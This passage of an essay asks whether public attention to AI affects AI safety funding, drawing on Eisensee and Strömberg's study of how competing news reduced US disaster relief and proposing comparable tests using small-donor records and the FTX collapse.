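Four waves are too few to rule out coincidence. Suppose attention peaked three times in twelve years, and a wave counts as a match if it begins within a year after a peak. Those three one-year windows cover a quarter of the period, so if four waves began at random times, at least two would match about 26% of the time. The table shows two matches, Musk's gift and the 2023 funders.

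A correlation between yearly totals for AI coverage and safety funding would not show that one affects the other. Both grew enormously between 2016 and 2025, and any two series that grow steadily will be correlated. The year-to-year changes are more informative, but a single gift such as Buterin's can dominate them.

The table may also understate the importance of attention, because it would miss a newcomer who gave anonymously after a peak, perhaps through an adviser such as Longview. Public announcements can make attention look more important than it was, because organisations often time them for periods of high public interest, such as the Bletchley summit.

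### A better test, from disaster relief

Researchers who study foreign aid face a similar problem. A severe earthquake draws both reporters and aid, so coverage and aid would be correlated even if coverage had no effect. Officials may also alert journalists to disasters they already plan to help with. Eisensee and Strömberg solved this in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007) by looking for events that push disasters out of the news without changing how much help the victims need.

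They give two storms in India as an example. One killed 250 people when there was little other news. American television covered it, and the victims received American relief. About a year later a storm killed 278 people on the same day as a school shooting near Atlanta. The networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and its victims received nothing from the American government.

Eisensee and Strömberg then tested the idea on 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The main American television networks covered about 10% of them, and the government's Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance provided relief for 19%. The study's two measures of competing news were whether the Olympic Games were taking place and how many minutes the evening news gave to its first three stories, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. On the day a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson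 of murder in 1995, those stories took up an average of 16.5 minutes on the three half-hour programmes.

When the top three stories took up 2.4 more minutes than usual, a disaster's chance of appearing on the news fell by 4 percentage points and its chance of receiving relief fell by 3. If lost coverage is the only reason why relief fell, the effect of coverage can be found by division:

effect of coverage on relief = 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75

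About three of every four disasters that lost their coverage also lost their relief. Combining both measures of competing news gives an estimate that coverage raises the chance of relief by 68 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be as low as about 20 points. It also applies only to disasters that make the news on a quiet day but not on a busy one. A huge earthquake will get relief with or without coverage, and a minor flood probably won't get it either way, so the average effect across all disasters is unlikely to exceed 16 points.

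The Olympics similarly reduced the chance of coverage by about 5 percentage points and of relief by about 6. Eisensee and Strömberg calculated that a disaster during the Games needed three times as many casualties as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief.

To check whether big events distract officials directly, whatever is on television, the study left out the four Summer Games that caused political disputes. The link between the Olympics and relief was just as strong. The study also left out the busiest third of news periods in each year, when officials were most likely to be distracted, and the effects were at least as large in the remaining periods.

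No comparable test of AI safety funding appears to exist, and the main difficulty is the small number of decisions. The disaster study had thousands of similar cases, and an ambassador could declare a disaster within days and release up to $25,000. A few people decide most safety funding, often over many months, so two weeks of Olympic coverage would hardly affect their decisions. Many events that displace AI in the news also affect donors in other ways. The collapse of FTX dominated the news in November 2022 and also destroyed a major funder.

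Data on small gifts come closest to meeting the requirements. A donation platform with dated records could compare giving on ordinary days with giving on days when unrelated events crowded out stories about AI. The result would apply to small donors, who supply little of the money, but not to large donors such as Moskovitz or Tallinn.

The FTX collapse might be more useful for testing whether money produces publicity. Some safety organisations lost promised grants, while similar ones with other funders did not. If grants led to coverage, the organisations that lost money should have appeared in the news less often in 2023 than the others. The comparison would need to account for how much each organisation lost and for the emergency grants Open Philanthropy made to replace some of that money.
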